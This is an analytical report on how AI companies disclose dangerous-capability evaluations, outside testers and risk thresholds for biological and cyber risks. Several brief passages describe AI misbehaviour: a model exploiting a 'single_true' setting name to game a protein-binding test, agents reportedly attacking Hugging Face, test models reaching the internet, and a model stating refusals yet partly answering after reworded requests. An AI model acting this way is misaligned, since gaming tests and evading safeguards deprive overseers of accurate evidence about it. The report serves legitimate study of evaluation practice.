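Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly and eight of them fully, counting a criterion as met if any test in any report met it. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. In the o3 report, OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a test of fixing mistakes in laboratory protocols, met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it at least partly, and a set of long questions about biological risks met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report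 met more than 5 of 19.

No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what findings would have overturned the conclusion.

The Opus 4 report shows why example questions matter. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a summary was enough to get credit. One example would have answered much of this. Anthropic could have removed the pathogen's name, and publishing one question would hardly have spoiled the test for later models.

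Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports were probably worse. Some companies had published no report for their main models. But the sample is tiny, and all three assessors had helped write STREAM. They acknowledge that reasonable people applying the same rubric could disagree with some of their judgements.

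### The same test in two formats

The o3 report shows how much a score can depend on a detail that few readers would notice. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its older model o1, so the new model appeared not to have improved.

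OpenAI used a format in which the model picks the one correct answer. This is easier than the format SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to select every true statement and no false ones. When SecureBio tested o3 and o1 in the harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

A plausible explanation is that the easier format no longer measured differences between the models. A model can often find one right answer by ruling out obviously wrong ones, but it has to judge each statement correctly to identify the whole set. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59 per cent may have been close to the limit of what the easier format can measure.

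Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in the harder format, a figure that OpenAI itself now cites in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So both models scored well above the experts, and the gap between the models was wider than it had seemed.

OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result. It did explain this for ProtocolQA, which it had made harder by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice.

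### Expert scores next to Gemini's

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report compares the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each. This shows that Gemini was improving, but not whether it was good at biology.

Reed and colleagues found scores for human experts in other publications and added them to the chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. Without the expert scores, the chart had seemed to show only modest progress.

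The new chart also has a flaw, which the researchers point out. It makes Gemini look better than it should against the experts on the virology test, because the experts took the test in a harder format. The expert scores also come from three separate studies, which may have used different definitions of "expert". These scores are still much more useful than none, but a report needs to explain its baseline in nearly as much detail as its result.

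The comparison shows that these six tests could not rule out danger from Gemini, though it does not show that Gemini was dangerous. Google DeepMind's conclusion therefore had to depend on something other than these results.

### What would have changed the company's mind?

The last of the three missing items is probably the most important. A company that wanted to provide it might write:

> We would have treated this model as dangerous if it had beaten the average expert on three of these five tests, or if any of our outside biologists had judged that it could guide a beginner through the whole process.

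Without a statement like this, a company can always find a reason why a high score doesn't count. It may say that the test was too easy, or that real laboratory work is harder. Such reasons are often correct, but they are more convincing if the company gave them before it saw the score.

OpenAI's safety framework refers to "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance, but OpenAI didn't state them in its 2025 report on o3. In the same year, Anthropic published a threshold for each test of Opus 4, but didn't explain how results above or below those thresholds would together determine the model's risk level.

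One objection is that a company may not be able to say in advance which combination of results would worry it. The science of these tests is young, and weighing eight tests, a red-teaming exercise and the opinions of a dozen experts takes judgement that can't be reduced to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only for an indicative set of results that the company could revise if it learned something new. That seems a fair compromise, because a company that changes its mind publicly at least has to give a reason.

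Safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company can therefore measure a model's ability precisely and then compare the result with a threshold as vague as "meaningful assistance".

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Two months before STREAM appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a blunter version of this case in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He looked at what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about biological weapons and cyberattacks. He mainly complained that the scores often looked high, and that the companies usually didn't explain why those scores indicated safety.

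OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of o3. It said o3 was nearing the highest score that one test could usefully measure, and on the other three, o3 matched or beat the experts. Stein-Perlman could not find out why OpenAI concluded from these results that o3 was just below that threshold rather than above it.

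Anthropic decided that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker, which is true but doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked those abilities. Stein-Perlman also noticed that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it called one biology test too easy to rule out danger. Anthropic used the test again in its next report without mentioning this.

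The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking exercises, but did not say what score would have been enough. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70 per cent of them. For one group of three exercises, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than a model that had already passed two of them. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable, but the company had not published a threshold.

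His second complaint was about elicitation, which is how well a test draws out what a model can do. Anthropic tested two models on a set of AI research tasks. The newer one scored 0.24 and the older one 0.21. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from the older model. If the two set-ups were comparable, METR's better elicitation raised the score by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 gained from the new model. Anthropic wrote that the scores were not directly comparable but did not give the details needed to check this.

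Meta concluded from low scores on some cyber tests that its models were far from dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but the new results invalidated Meta's argument that it was safe.

A test score also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Such jumps are possible because a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Whether ten attempts is fair depends on the threat, because an attacker can keep trying if they can tell immediately whether an attack has worked, but not if each answer takes a week in the laboratory to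 check.

The complaint about missing explanations is better supported than the one about elicitation. Anyone can check the reports for the explanations, and Reed and colleagues, who examined the same three reports by a more careful method, also found no account of what would have changed the conclusions. On elicitation, Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked and writes that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that poor elicitation has sometimes made a large difference, but they can't support his further claim that reported abilities are, overall, substantially weaker than the real ones.

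### The replies

Stein-Perlman raised the first objection himself in a comment under his post, saying that none of this may matter because he did not expect test results to have much effect on what companies do. At least one later case suggests that they can. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that a few days of new test results, together with expert assessments, meant the company could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber ability in its framework. OpenAI then tightened its security and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face not long before, so the test results were not its only reason to act.

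Another commenter defended requiring very high test scores before calling a model dangerous. The commenter argued that tests rarely require a model to remember a long project or learn on the job, so a model may do much better on them than in real work. This argument is reasonable, but a company that relies on it should still publish it. The same commenter could not see why, on this view, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

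The most serious argument for withholding details is security. A full account of the elicitation, for example, could help an attacker get more out of a model. But security isn't a plausible reason to leave out a baseline or a threshold. It is difficult to see how anyone could misuse the fact that virologists average 22 per cent on a test, or that a company would start to worry at 31 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published both kinds of figure.

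A more cynical reader, replying to a copy of *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* on another forum, asked why companies would ever explain themselves better when they gain by reporting only what flatters them. The reader thought outsiders could limit the damage by testing the public models themselves. SecureBio did this with o3 and o1, but it had written the questions. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same with Anthropic's 33 private questions.

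### What model reports include in 2026

McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and intended to update it, but no second version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Others have published similar advice. NIST, the American standards agency, drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, mainly for the technical staff who run them, and took comments on it until March. Canada's AI Safety Institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to begin by stating the purpose of a test and the decisions it should inform. A position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), lists what a reader would need to judge a claim such as "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation", including the scope and method of the test, the scoring criteria and the graders' qualifications. According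 to the paper, companies typically describe the method vaguely and use only internal testers.

Safety reports have improved on several points that critics raised in 2025. The long reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 show this progress, although both companies have released newer models since. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four tests to judge whether the model could help a beginner create a known biological threat, and gave an expert baseline and a threshold for each.

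| Test | Questions | Experts behind the baseline | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Most common expert answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
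| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology test now uses SecureBio's harder format. For three of the four tests, the threshold is the score an expert in the top fifth would get. OpenAI counted three results as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treated the model as dangerous in this respect.

The last column adjusts the scores for refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and marking a refusal wrong makes it look like ignorance. On the third test, the scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. To reach the threshold, the model would have needed to know ten of the 16 answers it refused to give. It very likely knew that many, since it got 86 per cent of the other questions right. Without the adjusted score, the model would have appeared to fall well short of the threshold.

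OpenAI also disclosed that a test it is now retiring had gone wrong. The model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, which outsiders could not have done.

OpenAI describes the questions in these tests but includes no example in the results. It lists the tools the model had for some tests, though its general description of elicitation is only that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", which almost any developer could say. It says laboratory studies might change its conclusion but doesn't say what result would.

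The thresholds for a more serious danger, helping an expert design a new pathogen, are also hard to interpret. OpenAI writes that they were difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored below all four thresholds. In one test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and a simple method using ESM-2, an openly available protein model, scored 0.288.

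Anthropic used the same kind of test from the same company, but it counts a result as notable if the model beats ESM-2 from its own knowledge, which its model did. Astra also beat ESM-2, by a wide margin, yet OpenAI reports its result as below the threshold. The set-ups differ (OpenAI gave its model 5,000 worked examples, and Anthropic gave none), so the results don't show which model is more capable. But they do show that a result reported as below a threshold means little unless the reader knows how high the threshold is.

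### When the scores don't decide the matter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It defines two biological and chemical threats and gives a benchmark of "notable capability" for each test. It also explains why each test related to new weapons matters. On the virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

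Anthropic doesn't rule out that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but concludes that it can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. The model passed benchmarks on both automated tests related to this danger. Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the American job market on one of them, which involves designing RNA sequences. The company regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, and bases its conclusion mainly on what people found when they worked with the model.

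The biologists and chemists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it seldom offered new ideas, and that it made overoptimistic plans and produced estimates that turned out to be guesses.

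This comes much closer to supporting its conclusion with evidence than the 2025 statement about Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic published the rating scale, the disagreement among the chemists and the weaknesses that decided its conclusion, so readers can see roughly what a more dangerous model would look like. But the conclusion now depends on judgements that are harder to check than a test score, and Anthropic doesn't say whether a single rating of 4 would have changed it.

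Some of Anthropic's own evidence also weighs against its conclusion. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant-disease specialist from those of teams without one. These specialists were not among the world's leading experts, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but the model had clearly made up for some missing expertise. Most of the red-teamers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

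A longer report can also be harder to interpret correctly. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined Anthropic's report on the previous model. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, and that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety under a reassuring headline. The analysts saw similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's reports, but thought Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors'.

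In 2025, the companies mostly argued that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic now treat their best models as capable of helping a beginner make a known biological weapon, and argue that safeguards keep the risk low. Capability tests can't support that argument, however well the company reports them. To judge it, readers need detailed red-teaming results, which STREAM doesn't cover.

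## Claims about outside testers and partners

Developers now base many of their conclusions on the judgement of people who tried the model, so readers need to know who those people were. Companies often say only that "external experts" tested a system. One safety framework promises testing by internal security teams, "supplemented by external experts". Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 10 per cent on their criterion for outside checks of safeguards, partly because the company didn't describe the process, the methods or the expertise it would look for.

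"Outside testing" can mean very different activities, even at a company that does a lot of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three: independent evaluations, in which an outside team applies its own tests; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and surveys of specialists who have tried the model on tasks from their own work. OpenAI used the second kind before releasing its gpt-oss model. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, and asked outsiders to review the experiment because few organisations could repeat it. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a review is a useful check, but people who read about an experiment can miss errors that they would find by running it.

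### What a reader needs to know

A claim about outside testing is informative if it answers most of these questions:

- Who were the testers, and what had they done before? Someone who has worked with viruses for ten years will notice things that a general software tester won't.
- What did they test? They may have measured what the model can do or tried to break its safeguards, and the version they used may not be the one on sale.
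- How much access and time did they have? A week with the filters on is a much weaker test than two months with them off.
- Who chose them, and who paid?
- What did they find, including anything that reflects badly on the company?
- Could they publish without the company's approval? If not, the absence of public criticism means little.

Readers should also ask about tests the company doesn't mention. A company that commissions five evaluations and reports only the two with the mildest findings may describe both accurately and still mislead readers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, therefore has evaluators explain how they have dealt with the risk of selective or missing reports.

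### What 20 evaluation reports disclosed

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this information appeared in 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on leading AI systems. They scored each report on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Item | What the report should explain | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
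| Limitations | What the evidence can't show | 1.30 |
| What | The scope and goal of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Justification | Why the evaluators chose their methods | 1.10 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | How the test relates to the real world | 0.56 |
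| Access | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the evaluators | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record of similar work. Seven gave some information about access and three about selection or payment, but none earned a 2 on either item. The three that covered selection or payment mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores, not with the evaluators.

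The sample includes 13 reports by developers on their own tests and seven by outside evaluators (METR, government institutes and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception). By the published scores, the outside reports averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the developers' reports. But all seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, so the evaluators were no more open than the developers about how they got the work. An expert the researchers interviewed suggested that report writers may lack time for such details, or may think a good technical description is enough to show the quality of the work.

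Like STREAM, the study scored the reporting rather than the tests, so a report would get full marks for review if it admitted that nobody had reviewed it and justified this. The sample of twenty reports is also small, and a three-point scale hides many differences. Scores for Google DeepMind's four documents alone ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

### Short access and confidential contracts

A later survey suggests that these gaps remained in January 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, and it is usually unclear whether they may discuss their work. Where the researchers found no published source, they relied on their own experience. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR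 and Apollo Research, so they know the contracts first-hand but could also benefit from more demand for audits.

Outside evaluators reportedly seldom get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days. Most can send the model requests and read its replies, but can't examine its inner workings or training data. A busy provider may also switch them to a weaker version without telling them. A claim that outsiders tested a model can therefore be true even if some of their results came from a weaker version.

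Contracts between AI developers and outside testers are almost always confidential, but OpenAI published excerpts from its own in November 2025. Under those terms, an evaluator must submit research to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, what the evaluator discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. Because "unreleased" applies to each version of a model, findings about a test version could stay confidential even after a slightly different version is released.

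OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. That removes the crudest conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may pressure evaluators to soften their conclusions. They compare the situation to Arthur Andersen's, which earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron while also earning $27 million from it for consulting.

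Evaluators can warn readers about such constraints. In its report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that no other report on its website had needed such approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, more recently, four developers let METR publish a report based on non-public information without requiring their approval. It also suggests that evaluators summarise their terms of engagement and state whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

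SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test in the previous section, has adopted rules of this kind. It discloses its funding and access, and lets developers identify confidential business information but not remove unfavourable findings. It also publishes its own reports "to avoid our findings being taken out of context". It isn't clear how SecureBio could follow these rules under an approval clause like OpenAI's, unless the two organisations negotiated different terms.

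### Two accounts of the same tests

In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named four outside evaluators of the model's biological and hacking abilities. SecureBio publishes its own account, so readers can compare it with the developer's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access and dates in OpenAI's account | Results in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release versions without content filters, 2 to 9 April | Higher than all expert scores on knowledge tests; no figures |
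| CAISI, a US government centre | Biology and hacking | A version representative of the released one and another that refused less; no dates | No broad increase in biological abilities over an older model; no figures |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Not stated | Success rates for each type of task; 7 of 11 long exercises solved |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking | A version representative of the released one and another that refused less; no dates | 90.5% on expert-level tasks with five attempts; one simulated network attack completed in 1 of 10 attempts |

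This is much more detailed than "external experts tested the model". But in its passages on SecureBio, CAISI and Irregular, OpenAI doesn't say how many people did the testing or who paid for it.

OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work is mostly faithful, and in places nearly word for word. OpenAI includes SecureBio's warning that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", and acknowledges that SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

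OpenAI wrote that the tested versions had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, but SecureBio's own summary doesn't support this. In it, SecureBio called the model's tendency to steer dangerous questions towards safer answers "consistent with previous leading OAI models such as GPT-5.4". One SecureBio test doesn't support the claim either. The new model refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4 was tested with safety filters on and the new model with them off.

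OpenAI also left out SecureBio's finding that users could weaken refusals by rewording a request. In its full report, SecureBio adds that the model sometimes stated a refusal and then gave part of the answer. On one task the model stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then proposed an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A reader who saw only OpenAI's description of the refusals as relatively robust would probably not expect this.

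Outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio revised its summary after sending it to OpenAI or OpenAI edited the text. SecureBio also reported that three of its researchers, all with PhDs, had spent about 22 hours talking with the models. That detail helps readers judge how much weight to give the findings about refusals, and OpenAI could easily have included it.

In the British case, the figures differ for a more innocent reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks with five attempts at each, and 66.7 per cent with one. The institute's own report gave an average of 71.4 per cent for its hardest tasks, according to Digital Today, which relied on another outlet's account. OpenAI's percentages and margins of error fit a set of only 21 tasks. If both figures come from that set, the gap between 66.7 and 71.4 per cent is one task. The 90.5 per cent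 figure makes the model look more dangerous, so OpenAI did not choose the flattering number.

CAISI's biological result is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI reported that the tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in abilities relevant to national security, which does not rule out a narrow one. The baseline was a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, rather than GPT-5.4. OpenAI described the scenarios only as hypothetical and relevant to national security. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most cases, but readers still cannot check the conclusion.

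Evaluators have continued to publish their own accounts of newer models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* distinguishes results for a version representative of the planned release from those for a "railfree" variant. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100 per cent on two of Irregular's groups of tasks, so those groups can no longer measure improvement in later models. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor.

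### Suppliers and clients

Many companies that report on AI safety did not build the models they use, so their reports depend partly on what their suppliers tell them. The Hiroshima answers showed that these companies often see little of their suppliers' work. According to Bogen and colleagues, the information a company needs may also be spread across its clients, partners and own departments. Some sellers of business software also had trouble applying questions about training data to themselves, because their customers control the data that goes in.

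Suppose an insurer runs a customer chatbot on another company's model and writes that its supplier "tests all models rigorously". Unless the supplier has shared more in private, the insurer knows only what the supplier has published. The supplier's tests may also not cover the risks that matter for the chatbot. A good result on biological weapons, for example, doesn't show whether the chatbot gives correct advice about an insurance claim. The insurer could instead name the model, cite the supplier's report, and describe its own tests of the chatbot.

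A list of well-known customers is no better as evidence, because it shows that they bought a product, not that they checked its safety. In the first Hiroshima round, some consulting firms described how they advise clients on AI, but these descriptions don't show whether the clients follow the advice.

Jaworski and Sutton found that only 19.2 per cent of British companies' annual reports from 2025 mentioned an AI supplier. Microsoft appeared in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Another 65 reports indicated that the company relied on an outside supplier but did not name it.

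The researchers write that 29.2 per cent of the reports that mention AI name a supplier. The true share is probably lower, because that percentage matches the count of all reports that mention a supplier, which appears to include reports that don't name one. When the researchers compared the software's labels with a person's, a third of the passages that the software had marked as mentioning a supplier did not mention one. They did not check whether the software had identified the right supplier or had correctly marked one as unnamed. A company that names no supplier may have built its own system or may hardly use AI.

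The study rated 64.5 per cent of the reports that mentioned suppliers as substantive, a much higher share than for risk, but a passage could meet part of that standard just by naming a supplier. From "We use Microsoft's AI tools", an investor can learn where the company might be vulnerable if Microsoft's service fails, but not whether anyone has tested the tools for the company's purposes. In the same year, 12.2 per cent of reports discussed AI risks from third parties or the supply chain, up from 0.3 per cent in 2020.

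### Why companies leave partners unnamed

A company may have good reasons not to name a partner. The contract may forbid it, or rivals might learn who supplies its data or security. A biologist who knows how to get dangerous answers out of a model may not want that known publicly. Clients may not want to reveal which systems they depend on. But an unnamed tester may also be inexperienced, or belong to a firm that earns most of its income from the developer, and readers can't tell these cases from the legitimate ones. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons to withhold information about outside assessments, but think these reasons are far from explaining all the gaps.

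Naming a partner lets others check the claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) shows that companies could either list their outside testers or say that they had commissioned tests but preferred not to name the testers. OpenAI named five, including METR and the American and British government institutes, any of which could have contradicted it. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that a misconfigured test environment had let models reach the internet during tests that Irregular was running. Because OpenAI named Irregular instead of writing "a testing partner", outsiders knew whom to ask and Irregular could respond.

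A company that can't give a name can still give most of the other details. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators describe their backgrounds anonymously and as a group. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives an example answer that refers to a data supplier only as "vendor A" but includes the instructions it received. OpenAI got no point for that item because it disclosed nothing about the instructions. An invented statement about an unnamed tester might read:

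> A security firm, which asked us not to name it, tested the released version for three weeks with its filters on. Four of its staff did the work, and all had previously broken other models' safeguards. We paid the firm, and our contracts provide about a tenth of its income. It found two ways around the filters, and we have closed one of them. It is free to publish its findings without our approval but has chosen not to.

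This would answer nearly all of a reader's questions except the firm's name. The company could also show the name, the contract and the full report to a government institute, as STREAM recommends for dangerous test details. ISED likewise recommends giving the public a general account and giving trusted bodies the more sensitive details. It also includes any conflict of interest in the minimum that evaluators should disclose.

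A company can also commit to the contents of a tester's report without publishing it. *Evaluation Cards* mentions hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. If the company publishes the report's hash on the day it receives the report, anyone who later sees the report can recalculate the hash and detect even a one-word change, so the company couldn't quietly improve the report. The hash doesn't show that the report was honest or that it was the only one.

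## Comparing companies that use different terms

Two companies can both describe their testing in detail and still be hard to compare, sometimes because they use different words for similar things. Stelling and colleagues list safety frameworks published under names such as "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier AI framework". The different names cause little confusion once a reader knows that they refer to the same kind of document.

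Using the same term with different meanings is worse than using different terms, because nothing alerts the reader to the difference. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk can involve as few as 51 deaths or serious injuries. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with the legal definitions in separate documents, so the meaning of "catastrophic risk" can differ between the company's own documents.

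Companies' reports also differ in what they cover. An OpenAI system card usually covers one model. Anthropic publishes system cards too, but its risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all the models it has released to the public and some it uses only internally. The misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two models and deals with the others in about a page. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, but repeats the full assessment for a later version only if it thinks new abilities could undermine its earlier conclusion. Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire often describe the whole company.

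### Danger levels for biological and chemical weapons

The table compares the levels in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in December.

| Company and level | Definition | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
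| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic's judgement; its policy names no test or score in advance | Filters, access controls, red-teaming and security at least as strong as the present ones |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | The model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with effects at least as bad as COVID-19 | The same | Equally strong protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
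| OpenAI: High | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tests with indicative thresholds, then judgement | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people | The same | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google: tracked level | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Early-warning tests, with experts as needed | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release |
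| Google: uplift level 1 | The model helps such attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | An "alert threshold" prompts a closer assessment | The same, plus a safety case and stronger protection of the weights |

(A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.)

Anthropic's level for non-novel weapons corresponds fairly well to OpenAI's High level. Both describe a person with basic technical knowledge who gets help with a known kind of weapon. If each company treats a model as having reached its level, the two companies are making roughly the same claim about the danger.

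Anthropic's level for novel weapons resembles OpenAI's Critical level, but the two companies assume different users. Anthropic assumes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist, while OpenAI assumes an expert. A model could reach Anthropic's level but not OpenAI's if it could replace the missing specialist but wasn't much use to someone who already is one. Also, only OpenAI ties this level to safeguards during development.

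Google's levels are the hardest to match to the other companies' levels. Google defines them by the attackers' resources and the expected harm, not by the attackers' skill or the novelty of the weapon, and includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Uplift level 1 is closest to the first pair because it also concerns people without large resources. The other two companies have no counterpart to the tracked level, and Google has no separate level for well-funded teams that develop new weapons.

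The names of the levels are little help in comparing companies. "Level 1" is Google's highest level in this area, while "High" is the lower of OpenAI's two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that High used to be the third of four levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" originally referred to the safeguards a model required, not to how dangerous it was.

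The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes that people already have the best AI models of 2023, so any help those models could give doesn't count.

These differences matter when comparing results. A table that the Future of Life Institute compiled in late 2025 shows that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry, while Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its alert threshold. These ratings don't establish that Gemini was less dangerous, because the companies used different sets of tests, and even the virology test they both used came in different formats.

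### Cyberattacks, and levels that move

The companies' levels for cyberattacks are even harder to match. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level, Google has one level, and Anthropic's current policy has none. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities, but it has no level that it could report a model reaching. Google's single level doesn't show whether a model is closer to OpenAI's High or Critical level.

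"Crossing a threshold" is also ambiguous. In the 2025 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the level itself. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, which is different from saying that the model had them. A headline could describe both cases as a model crossing a company's danger threshold.

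How a company responds when a model reaches a given level can depend on its competitors. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). So two companies could reach equivalent levels and respond differently without either breaking its own policy.

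Companies also change their levels over time. Anthropic (2026) revised its definition for novel weapons in May, so its statements before and after that may not refer to the same danger. Anthropic does publish a list of changes and, for each update since its February 2026 rewrite, a marked-up copy. Stelling and colleagues note that without such records, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a weakened commitment.

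### What companies mean by red-teaming

"Red-teaming" covers at least five activities:

- Attacks on a model's safeguards. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, "internal red-teaming" means an automated search for ways past the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the results with what outsiders had found for rewards between April and September 2026.
- Attacks on the company itself. Google uses the term for exercises that imitate well-resourced hackers, and Anthropic's security plans from 2024 include physical red-teaming of its premises.
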